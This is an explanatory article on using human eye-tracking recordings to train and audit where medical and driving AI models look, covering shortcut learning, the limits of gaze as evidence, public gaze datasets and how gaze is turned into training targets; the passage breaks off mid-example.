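# Human gaze data for training and auditing where AI models look

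## What eye tracking records and how it is used with AI models

Human gaze data are recordings of where people look while they do a visual task, such as reading an X-ray, driving a car or searching a photograph for an object. Machine-learning researchers use them to train models to give weight to the places people looked at, and to check whether a trained model relies on the evidence a skilled person would use. They do both because a model can be accurate for the wrong reason.

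In the standard example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), and ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

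To test whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from, the team trained another network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A map of the image regions that influenced its answers highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Because the map came from this network and not the pneumonia network, it is only indirect evidence for the common retelling that the pneumonia network relied on the token. Most of the rest of the image also revealed the hospital. On average, about 36 of the map's 49 squares were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the hospital.

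Zech and colleagues provided better evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from as a cue. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospital systems and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the systems. When the cases were split evenly, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on images from the two systems and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

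A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task is about. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a shortcut that a model uses from a correlation in the data that it may never use, and adds that being able to read hospital information from a model's internal state does not prove the model uses it. By that standard, the hospital-naming network shows that a shortcut is available, and the experiment with shifted cases shows that networks use it.

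Shortcuts have turned up repeatedly since. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Chest drains can also act as a shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a drain in the image means somebody has already made the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of a drain shortcut in the later layers, but their drain labels were unreliable and had missed a drain in three of five images they inspected by eye.

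Newer systems can fail more crudely, by ignoring the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "Yes" whatever the image. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present.

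An accuracy score alone would not have revealed any of this. One remedy is to find out which parts of an image an expert uses and require the model to rely on the same parts. An eye tracker partly records which parts the expert uses.

### Fixations, scanpaths and gaze maps

Gaze carries information about a task because human vision is sharp only at its centre. The fovea, the part of the retina that resolves fine detail, covers about the central two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, and sharpness falls off continuously outside it. People therefore keep moving their eyes, in jumps called saccades, to bring new spots onto the fovea. According to the review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, people make about three saccades a second, each lasting about 20 to 50 milliseconds, and take in almost nothing during them. They take in detail during fixations,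 the pauses between saccades, which last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average.

People look directly at only part of a scene. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes a recording of a person making a peanut butter sandwich. Nearly all the fixations fall on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands, and large parts of the surroundings never receive one. If people look mostly at what the task requires, then a record of their gaze also roughly shows what the task requires, and they produce it without drawing boxes or writing labels.

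Asking people afterwards where they looked cannot replace eye tracking. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places they thought they had fixated. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

Most modern eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye, which makes a small reflection on the cornea. A camera films the eye, and the device works out the direction of gaze from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The raw output is a stream of time-stamped screen coordinates. Software then groups the coordinates into fixations by some rule, for instance that the gaze must stay in one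 place for at least 100 milliseconds. Researchers choose the rule, so two laboratories can extract different fixations from the same recording. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and found that their definitions varied widely, with no apparent relation to background or experience.

A scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations on an image. Scanpaths differ considerably from one viewing to the next, and for many purposes researchers pool them into a gaze map, an image-shaped grid of how much fixation each place received. They usually blur the map and scale it to sum to one. If fixation *i* lands at point *f*ᵢ and lasts *d*ᵢ, a common formula makes the value at point *x* proportional to Σᵢ *d*ᵢ · exp(−|*x* − *f*ᵢ|² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width of the blur. Wu and Wolfe point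 out that a gaze map loses temporal order, so it cannot show whether a radiologist went straight to a lesion or came to it last.

### Model maps and reliance

Comparing human gaze with a model also requires a map from the model, which can come from attention weights, attribution methods or locations that the model reports. The term "attention map" is ambiguous. *Shedding light on ai in radiology* (Neves, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a heatmap of radiologists' fixations, while many machine-learning papers use it for a picture of a network's internal weights. Calling the human record a "gaze map" and anything that comes from the machine a "model map" avoids this confusion.

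Most current vision-language models are built on transformers, which compute attention weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each computing weights for how much each patch should contribute to the next computation. A head's weights sum to one, so a heatmap over the image can show each patch's share.

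A large attention weight does not prove a large effect on the model's answer. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of one vision transformer on 200 chest X-rays. One head favoured the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, in 62% of the images. On one X-ray it put 0.346 of its weight on a single corner patch, when an equal share would have been 0.005. Switching off this head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest disease changed the diagnosis in 10 of the 200 images. The diagnosis changed about as often where the head had concentrated its weight on the corner (4.9%) as where it had not (5.2%). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, but the text may also have hardly mattered to the diagnosis, and switching off heads does not show which explanation is right. They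 also painted over the text, but in that test they measured where the head's attention went, not whether the diagnosis changed.

An attribution map is computed backwards from the model's output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes how sensitive the model's score for one diagnosis is to each feature channel in a late layer of the network. It weights each channel's activation map by this sensitivity, sums the maps and keeps only the positive values, which produces a coarse heatmap for that diagnosis. The heatmap is tied more closely to the model's answer than attention weights are, but the sensitivities measure the effect of tiny changes to the network's internal values, not the effect of covering a region of the image.

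Vision-language models can also state a location. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini-3-Flash an image, a question and the correct answer, and asks for the coordinates of boxes around the things needed to verify that answer. These boxes may be excellent evidence for the answer, but they cannot show how Gemini would have reached it, because the prompt included the answer. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a system that judges whether an image supports a claim, separates locating evidence from reaching an answer even more clearly. It first settles on a verdict with a written justification. A language model then extracts a phrase from the justification, and a separate object detector finds the phrase in the image, so the location of the box does not affect the verdict.

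All these maps are stand-ins for reliance. A model relies on a region if changing that region changes its output, which can be tested by changing the region and running the model again. *CheXthought* (2026) did a simple version of this test by blacking out the part of a chest X-ray that shows a given disease and counting how often a model still reported the disease. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose vision-language model, did so in 19.6% of cases overall. The rate was 0% for an enlarged heart and 75% for fluid around the lungs.

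In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared heatmaps with how much a model relies on each part of an image. They covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn, recorded how far the answer of the medical model MedGemma-4B shifted, and compared these shifts with heatmaps from six methods. For three versions of the model, heatmaps from four methods correlated negatively with the measured shifts, between −0.18 and −0.28, and those from the other two had correlations near zero. The size of these correlations depends on the images and on how the patches are covered, but the results are reason enough not to treat a heatmap as a measurement of reliance.

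### Gaze supervision and gaze audits

Gaze supervision uses recorded gaze as an extra training signal. In one common form, training penalizes the model both for wrong answers and for differences between its map and the gaze map, with larger differences penalized more. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) presents GazeX, a vision-language model for chest X-rays whose pretraining, the broad first stage of training, included radiologists' eye tracking. Such recordings can teach a model where to look, which a label such as "pneumothorax" does not. Radiologists assessing cloudy areas in the lungs looked across both lungs, while for pneumothorax they concentrated on the top and the outer edges, where the escaped air typically shows.

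A gaze audit compares a model with recorded gaze, without changing the model, to judge whether it uses the right evidence. In a small example, *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) compares the X-ray heatmaps predicted by its model, CoGaze, with heatmaps of radiologists' gaze on held-out validation images. The researchers interpret the agreement as a sign that the model captures expert-like visual attention. However, CoGaze was trained with gaze data, so its training already aimed at this kind of agreement.

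Such work relies on few experts. Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning*, reviewed 31 studies that combine gaze with machine learning on medical images, and many of them used gaze data from a single radiologist.

### The chain of inference

Gaze is seldom of interest here for its own sake. It stands in for something nobody can record directly, the evidence behind a judgement. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, advise researchers who use eye movements as such a proxy to spell out the reasoning between their theory and their data, including the extra assumptions it needs. For gaze and AI models the reasoning has four links:

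1. The expert looked at a certain place in the image.
2. The expert used what was there to reach the judgement.
3. The model's map picks out the same place.
4. The model's output depends on that place.

Suppose a radiologist and a model both report a pneumothorax. The eye tracker records a long fixation at the top of the left lung, and the model's heatmap is bright there. Concluding that the model based its diagnosis on the same evidence as the radiologist requires accepting all four statements, but the recording and the heatmap provide direct evidence about only the first and the third.

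*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* notes that looking at something does not establish that the viewer understood it. Radiologists sometimes miss a lesion while looking straight at it. Researchers also dispute how much a model's attention weights explain about its output.

Training and auditing use the chain differently. A developer who trains on gaze tries to establish the third link by pushing the model's map towards the expert's, and hopes that the fourth will follow. An auditor checks whether the third link holds and infers from that whether the fourth does. Neither procedure, by itself, tests whether changing the image changes the answer.

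## What a fixation shows about the evidence an expert used

Radiologists' mistakes are a good test of whether looking at a place means using what is there. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. They sorted the missed nodules by where and for how long the clinician had looked, using a rule that Brunyé and colleagues describe. A miss was a search error if the clinician never fixated the nodule. It was a recognition error if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, which they took to mean that the clinician had not picked it out from the background. It was a decision error if the gaze stayed longer, because they assumed that the clinician had then noticed the spot and wrongly dismissed it. About 30% of the misses were search errors,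 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

In about 70% of the misses, the clinician looked at the nodule but did not report it. In a recognition error, the clinician looked at the nodule without using it as evidence. In a decision error, the clinician arguably did use it, but drew the wrong conclusion. Only the 600-millisecond cut-off separates the two types. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off can misclassify errors.

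Other researchers use different time and distance limits. In *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan used a cut-off of one second. They tracked four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays that contained 33 nodules in total. The radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and for more than a second in 65% of the misses. The 600-millisecond rule would have classed at least that share as decision errors. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* counts gaze that falls within about 1.1 degrees of a box around the lesion.

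The proportions also change with the type of image. According to the review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are relatively rare when radiologists look for lung cancer in CT scans. These scans show the chest as a stack of thin slices, so structures overlap less. In a CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue on average, but each radiologist's gaze passed near 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules. The share of these nodules that they detected ranged from 47 out of 100 to 103 out of 124, so even the radiologist with the highest rate missed 21 nodules they had looked near.

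Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last case. Twenty did not notice it, although 12 of them had looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe add that the radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the five slices and fixated the gorilla for 329 milliseconds on average, which suggests recognition errors. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Expertise gave little protection, although *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that all the novices in the experiment missed the gorilla.

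The gorilla experiment shows that an expert can look directly at something large and strange without noticing it, and one kind of case is enough to show this. Radiologists have objected that gorillas, unlike unexpected tumours, do not occur in lungs. That is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate how often radiologists miss tumours. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes later tests with medically relevant surprises, such as a large breast mass.

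### Evidence taken in without a fixation

Experts also use information from places they never fixate. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers saw a chest X-ray for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. When a nodule lay five degrees from fixation, they still detected it about half as often as when it lay at fixation. The useful area around a fixation also varies with the size of the target and the clutter around it. Any statement about how much of an image a radiologist "covered" therefore depends on an assumed radius around each fixation.

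A single glance can also be enough for a rough diagnosis. When Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short for a useful eye movement, the radiologists classified about 70% correctly. With unlimited time, they classified nearly all of them correctly.

The mammogram experiments that Wu and Wolfe review suggest that radiologists also use evidence a gaze map cannot locate. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists a mammogram for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds and asked whether they would call the patient back. The radiologists did better than chance at every duration. When asked to mark the most suspicious place, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that something was wrong. They could even tell normal from abnormal using a picture of the patient's other breast, which contained no lesion. In a further experiment, radiologists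 detected the signal of abnormality in mammograms taken three years before the cancer became visible. They seem to respond to the texture of the whole breast, which has no particular location.

Gaze is a much better guide for small, local findings. In the CT study, 990 of 992 correct detections lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. But attention can shift faster than the eyes, so in some of these cases the radiologist may have looked at the nodule only to confirm what they had already detected.

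### Looking and awareness on the road

Drivers make the same mistake as the radiologists who missed the gorilla. In a "looked but failed to see" crash, a driver checks for traffic, pulls out and hits a vehicle, often a motorcycle, that they report never having seen. Expectation seems to affect what drivers miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Motorcycles Are Missed Because Drivers Aren't Looking for Them* describes an experiment in which 65% of participants missed a motorcycle and 31% missed a taxi in the same position.

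Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, put eye-tracking glasses on 45 drivers in a simulator, stopped the simulation as each driver began to pull out in front of approaching vehicles, and asked which vehicles were there. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, and 11 of the 16 had fixated it. Those 11 had looked at the unreported motorcycle for about as long as at one they reported on another trial. But on the trials where they failed to report it, they then turned their heads more often before pulling out (1.55 times against 0.64), and more time passed after their last look at the motorcycle (2.2 seconds against 1.0).

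Robbins and colleagues suggest that some drivers see the motorcycle and then forget it while they take in the rest of the junction. The comparison involves only 11 drivers, and nobody can observe the forgetting. If they are right, a person can take in evidence properly and forget it before deciding, and the fixation will look the same as one that informed the decision.

Drivers also look at things that have nothing to do with driving. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CUEING*, tried to remove such gaze from two collections of driving videos, BDD-A and DADA-2000. They ran an object detector over each frame and kept only the gaze inside boxes around ten kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. They then trained models to predict which objects a driver looks at, using either the original or the filtered DADA-2000 data, and tested them all on unfiltered data. Training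 on the filtered data raised the accuracy of their own model from 78.42% to 85.80%, but lowered that of an older model, CDNN, from 47.04% to 41.18%.

Even the improvement is doubtful, because the reported scores are inconsistent. Precision, the share of the model's picks that the driver had looked at, fell from 52.50% to 48.42%. Recall, the share of looked-at objects that the model picked, rose from 57.04% to 62.12%. On a fixed set of test objects, those two changes together would have lowered accuracy to about 76%.

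The filter also deletes useful gaze. In one frame the driver had good reason to watch some bushes, but bushes were not among the ten kinds of object, so the filtered map was empty. More fundamentally, filtering this way fixes in advance which objects matter for driving, and developers who collect gaze usually hope to learn that from the drivers.

*MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) models awareness separately from gaze. It defines "attended awareness" as the parts of a scene that a person has recently attended to and is probably still aware of. The model takes a video and a noisy gaze recording and produces a map of awareness. Its training encourages awareness to rise where the person looks, move with the objects in the scene and fade gradually. After a person glances away from the car in front, the awareness map therefore still includes the car for a while, but a map of current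 gaze does not.

To train a model to estimate what a viewer is aware of, researchers recorded 23 people watching driving videos. Annotators then watched clips of about ten seconds with the gaze marked on them and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the viewer was aware of a particular spot. With the least noise in the gaze input, the model's mean squared error was 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.357 for a simpler method that blurred past gaze and carried it along with the motion in the video. But the annotators judged awareness from the marked gaze, so they would probably have given a high rating to a driver who looked straight at a motorcycle and failed to notice it. The result shows that the model reproduces how other people interpret gaze, which may differ from what the viewers were aware of.

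### When recorded gaze misleads a model

Misleading fixations may also explain a surprising result with egocentric video, which shows an activity from the point of view of the person doing it. Min and Corso (2020), in *Integrating Human Gaze into Attention for Egocentric Activity Recognition*, trained networks to recognise kitchen activities such as cutting a cucumber. One version received the person's recorded gaze during both training and testing. Two others learned to predict gaze from the video and received no recorded gaze during testing. The version given recorded gaze at both stages had the lowest average accuracy across activities, at 59.56%, compared with 61.24% and 62.84% for the two that predicted gaze.

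Min and Corso write that predicted gaze worked better than recorded gaze "probably" because some recorded gaze does not match what the person was attending to. In their examples, the person is mixing pasta or moving bacon around while the recorded gaze rests on the background instead of the pan. Either measurement error or a person attending to one place while looking at another could cause this mismatch. Predicted gaze may also have worked better because training adjusted it partly to help recognise the activity, which could move it towards useful places even where the recording was accurate. The comparison did not include a version without gaze, so it does not show that recorded gaze did harm.

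### Task, expertise and habit

What people look at depends on what they are trying to do. Gopinath and colleagues showed viewers the same driving videos with different tasks. Sometimes the viewers watched for hazards, sometimes they had to look only at the road structure, and sometimes they also had to read snippets of text on the screen. In the same frame, some viewers looked steadily at a crossing pedestrian or vehicle, while others glanced at it or missed it. A person's usual role also matters. Silva's *A scoping review investigating motorcyclists’ visual gaze using eye-tracking methodology* reports that motorcyclists look at the road surface more than car drivers do.

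Experienced radiologists tend to fixate less of an image than beginners, partly because they know which areas they can skip. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study in which novice pathologists looked more than experts at regions that stood out visually but were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and returned to them nearly three times as often. A beginner's gaze map can therefore cover more of the image than an expert's but include less of the diagnostic evidence.

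Experts doing the same task also search differently. The radiologists in the gorilla experiment fell roughly into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, and "scanners" looked widely across each slice and scrolled slowly. Wu and Wolfe say there is not enough evidence to recommend either method. A model trained on one radiologist's gaze may learn that radiologist's habits along with the medical evidence.

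A recording also doesn't show which finding the radiologist was checking at each moment. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) labels fixations with this information, which required assuming a search strategy. One assumption is that the radiologist works through a checklist, looking for one finding at a time, and another is that the radiologist considers all the findings at once. The result was three differently labelled datasets made from the same two collections of recordings.

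### Recovering some of the missing information

One way to narrow these gaps is to measure dwell time, the total time the gaze stays on a region. In the experiment by Manning and colleagues, radiologists spent less than a second on 80% of the places they correctly judged to be clear, but more than a second on nearly 80% of the places where they reported a nodule, rightly or wrongly. Long dwell can also reveal something that the report omits. When Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything, the radiologists performed better on a second look.

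A radiologist can dwell on a place for a long time and still reach the wrong answer. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* found that false alarms received the longest dwell times. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, specialists who graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease dwelt slightly longer when they were wrong about mild cases than when they were right (1.12 seconds against 0.99). Dwell time is better evidence that a place held the expert's attention than that the place supported the diagnosis.

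Looking for agreement between readers can filter out individual habits, but not mistakes the readers share. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* compared the gaze of five radiologists on each of 41 chest X-rays, using a grid of 16 squares. The radiologists consistently spent the most time on the four central squares, which contain the lungs and heart. The grid is too coarse to show much about individual findings, and people tend to look near the middle of any image, so some of this agreement would occur without medical training.

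Spoken reports come closest to supplying the missing information, because radiologists can name what they are considering. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists talked through their search of chest X-rays that could contain more than one abnormality. The researchers classified fewer of the misses as decision errors when they used what the radiologists said than when they used dwell time alone. But talking also changed the behaviour under study. The radiologists missed fewer second abnormalities, perhaps because they searched more deliberately. Dictated reports can also link fixations to findings, if developers accept some assumptions about timing.

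A fixation shows, within the accuracy of the eye tracker, that the expert had a place in sharp view for a certain time and could have used what was there. If the expert then reports a finding at that place, it is reasonable to infer that the place supplied some of the evidence. The lack of a fixation on a place is much weaker evidence that the expert ignored it, because a radiologist may have checked the area while looking a few degrees away, or formed an impression of the whole image at first glance. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model uses the wrong evidence just because it relies on a place that no expert fixated.

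## Choosing recordings and turning them into training targets

To train a model on gaze, a developer first chooses the recordings, because no processing can make up for a recording of the wrong task. The developer then converts the recordings into targets for the model's map to match. One recording can produce quite different targets, depending on how the developer weights, blurs and cuts it.

### The main public recordings

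Research on chest X-rays mostly reuses three sets of recordings. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of one radiologist dictating reports on 1,083 emergency-department images, split about equally between normal chests, pneumonia and heart failure. *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues) describes recordings of three radiologists who only had to decide whether images from SIIM-ACR, a public competition set, showed a pneumothorax. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest of the three sets, in which five radiologists dictated reports on 2,616 images.

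A fourth set, *GazeSearch*, reuses the Karargyris and REFLACX recordings. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues filtered them so that each remaining scanpath leads to one finding, such as an enlarged heart.

Most work on driving uses two datasets, DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017, *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*) recorded DR(eye)VE by putting eye-tracking glasses on eight people driving on real roads. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017, *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*) recorded BDD-A by showing dashboard videos to 45 people in a laboratory. COCO-Search18, a standard dataset for visual search, records where ten people looked as they searched photographs for everyday objects such as a fork or a clock.

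| Set | Images or video | Observers | Task | Tracker | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karargyris | 1,083 chest X-rays | 1 radiologist | Dictate a report | Gazepoint GP3, 60 Hz | One person's habits; no contrast adjustment; sizeable vertical error |
| SIIM-ACR gaze | 1,170 chest X-rays | 3 radiologists | Pneumothorax, yes or no | Tobii Pro Nano | One finding; no dictation |
| REFLACX | 2,616 chest X-rays, 3,032 recordings | 5 radiologists | Dictate a report | EyeLink 1000 Plus, 1,000 Hz | Only 109 images shared between radiologists; gaze mixes many findings |
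| GazeSearch | 2,081 chest X-rays | Same radiologists as Karargyris and REFLACX | Search for one of 13 findings, reconstructed afterwards | Same as the originals | Filter assumes where radiologists should look; artificial first fixation |
| DR(eye)VE | 74 five-minute drives, 555,000 frames | 8 drivers | Drive | SMI glasses, 60 Hz | One driver per scene; gaze mostly on the road ahead |
| BDD-A | 1,232 ten-second videos | 45 viewers, at least 4 per video | Watch as a driving instructor | EyeLink 1000, 1,000 Hz | Nobody was driving |
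| COCO-Search18 | 6,202 photographs | 10 viewers | Find a named object | EyeLink 1000 | Short scanpaths; no professional expertise |

The SIIM-ACR gaze set has 1,170 images. Saab and colleagues started with 5,777 X-rays, recorded gaze on a sample of 1,170 and kept the other 4,607 as a test set without gaze. *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (2024) gives the correct size and reports that 268 of the images show a pneumothorax. Beckmann and Risse (2026), in *FixationFormer*, incorrectly give the size as over 3,000 images.

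Researchers also use different numbers of images from the Karargyris set. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* uses 1,017 of the 1,083, because some files did not match and some image identifiers were missing. *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* uses 1,072. Small differences between published scores on this set may therefore come from differences in the images rather than the methods.

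The Karargyris and REFLACX images both come from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays from one Boston hospital. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) reports 63 records that appear in both sets. A developer who trains on one set and tests on the other has to remove these records first, along with any other images of the same patients.

### How much a recording adds to the average

People's gaze follows similar patterns across images, so a recording may contain little information about the particular image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested this by having the radiologists draw ellipses around the abnormalities after dictating each report. The gaze map from a reading had an average correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses on the same X-ray. A single map, averaged over many X-rays and fitted to the position of each patient's lungs and heart, had a correlation of 0.326. Much of the match therefore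 comes from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray.

The pattern is even stronger in driving, where people look mostly towards the vanishing point. *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average of all the training maps had a correlation of 0.48 with drivers' gaze in new DR(eye)VE sequences, and the best trained network reached only 0.55. In stretches where the driver's gaze departed from its usual place, the correlations fell to 0.17 for the average map and 0.30 for the network.

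Those stretches make up about a fifth of DR(eye)VE. For the 2017 version, annotators sorted them by cause. In some, the driver was performing an action such as turning or overtaking. In others, the driver was looking at an advertisement, the tracker had failed, or the gaze reflected personal experience, such as reading a sign on an unfamiliar road. Developers can use these labels to remove measurement errors and distraction while keeping glances that helped with driving.

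BDD-A avoids the shortage of eventful moments by using only videos in which the driver brakes in a busy area. The viewers imagined themselves as driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. Xia and colleagues also ran this procedure on 200 clips from DR(eye)VE and compared the viewers' gaze with the original driver's. The gaze maps from the laboratory viewers covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the driver's maps did. In 71% of 736 trials, online raters judged the laboratory map closer to where a good driver would look.

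In that comparison, each laboratory map pools several viewers' gaze, while each in-car map comes from one driver. Pooling alone could explain why the laboratory maps covered more objects. The raters also judged where a good driver should look, which may differ from where people look when they have to steer. *CoCAtt* (2021) calls laboratory gaze of this kind less credible because the participants were not driving. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) shows a BDD-A frame in which the gaze map misses an approaching vehicle, and warns against using such maps to train safety-critical systems. For rare hazards, developers may have no better option than laboratory gaze, since few drivers meet one while wearing an eye tracker.

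### Substitutes for eye tracking

Researchers have tried several cheaper ways to record where people look. One is to blur an image except for a small area around the mouse cursor, so viewers must move the mouse to see detail. SALICON contains these mouse movements for a large set of everyday photographs, although Palazzi and colleagues describe the data as clicks. In a related method, viewers click on a blurred image to reveal small sharp circles. Both methods work online with thousands of people. But hands move more slowly than eyes, and the blur removes detail that viewers could otherwise see in their peripheral vision, so the result is closer to a list of places that people chose to inspect than to a scanpath.

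Webcam tracking records the eyes themselves, but an ordinary webcam lacks the infrared light that produces the reflection dedicated trackers use. Its errors are commonly several degrees. That may be good enough to tell which side of a screen someone is looking at, but not whether a radiologist fixated a lung nodule.

Inexpensive dedicated trackers can be enough when people look at things on purpose. *Expected exponential loss for gaze-based video and volume ground truth annotation* describes annotators who follow an object through a video with their eyes while a $200 tracker records them, so they don't have to outline the object in every frame. Deliberate looking produces cleaner labels than natural viewing, but it is extra work. A hospital could in principle record natural viewing during routine reading.

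In medicine, the main alternative to gaze data is boxes or ellipses drawn by experts. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, compared ellipses with gaze by training networks to locate ten kinds of abnormality. All the networks also trained on about 187,500 X-rays with diagnostic labels but no locations. The study scored them by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and drawn regions divided by the area they cover together. The network trained without location data scored 0.201, the one trained on gaze 0.256 and the one trained on ellipses 0.335.

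With only 15% of the ellipses, the network scored 0.257, about the same as with all the gaze data. In this experiment, it took roughly seven X-rays with gaze to match one with ellipses. Gaze could still be the better choice if radiologists produce it at no extra cost.

How well gaze substitutes for ellipses also depends on the finding. For an enlarged heart, gaze did not improve the score (0.379, against 0.386 without it), while ellipses raised it to 0.747. A radiologist can probably judge the size of a heart from a few fixations that do not cover its whole outline.

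### From eye positions to fixations

Converting gaze starts with calibration, which links eye positions to points on the screen. The REFLACX radiologists looked at 13 targets, and repeated this at least every 25 images in the main phase. The researchers accepted a calibration only if the average error was below 0.6 degrees and the largest was below 1.5 degrees. They also discarded a recording if the tracker lost the eye for more than three seconds straight or for more than 15% of the time.

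Karargyris and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker with nine targets at the start of each session of up to 30 images. To measure the remaining error, they inserted 59 images that showed only a white dot. The recorded gaze missed the dot by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically. The radiologist sat 28 inches from a 27-inch screen, so the vertical error was about 1.4 degrees, or 5% of the screen's height. If a model divides the image into 14 rows of patches, this error is 0.7 of a row, enough to put many fixations in the wrong patch.

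Gu, Day and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies*, reduced this problem by randomly rotating and flipping the images for each viewer. If a tracker always places gaze slightly too low, the error then points in different directions on the original image and partly cancels when researchers pool the viewers' data.

The next task is to convert gaze positions to image positions. Radiologists zoom and pan, so the REFLACX software stored which part of the X-ray was on the screen at the start of each fixation. In DR(eye)VE, the driver wore eye-tracking glasses that filmed the road, while the main video came from a camera on the roof. Palazzi and colleagues matched visual landmarks between the two views to transfer each gaze point, but the matching failed in some frames.

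Software then separates fixations from saccades. For REFLACX, it used thresholds for the eye's distance moved, speed (35 degrees per second) and acceleration. Some researchers, including Gu and colleagues, skip this step and blur the raw samples directly. At 60 samples a second, a 600-millisecond fixation contributes 36 samples and a 100-millisecond one contributes six, so longer fixations automatically count for more. However, a few samples from saccades remain in the map.

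### From fixations to a target

Suppose a model divides an image into a row of four patches. A radiologist fixates the first for 600 milliseconds, the second for 300 and the third for 100, and never fixates the fourth. Dividing the time on each patch by the total gives the gaze distribution

G = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0).

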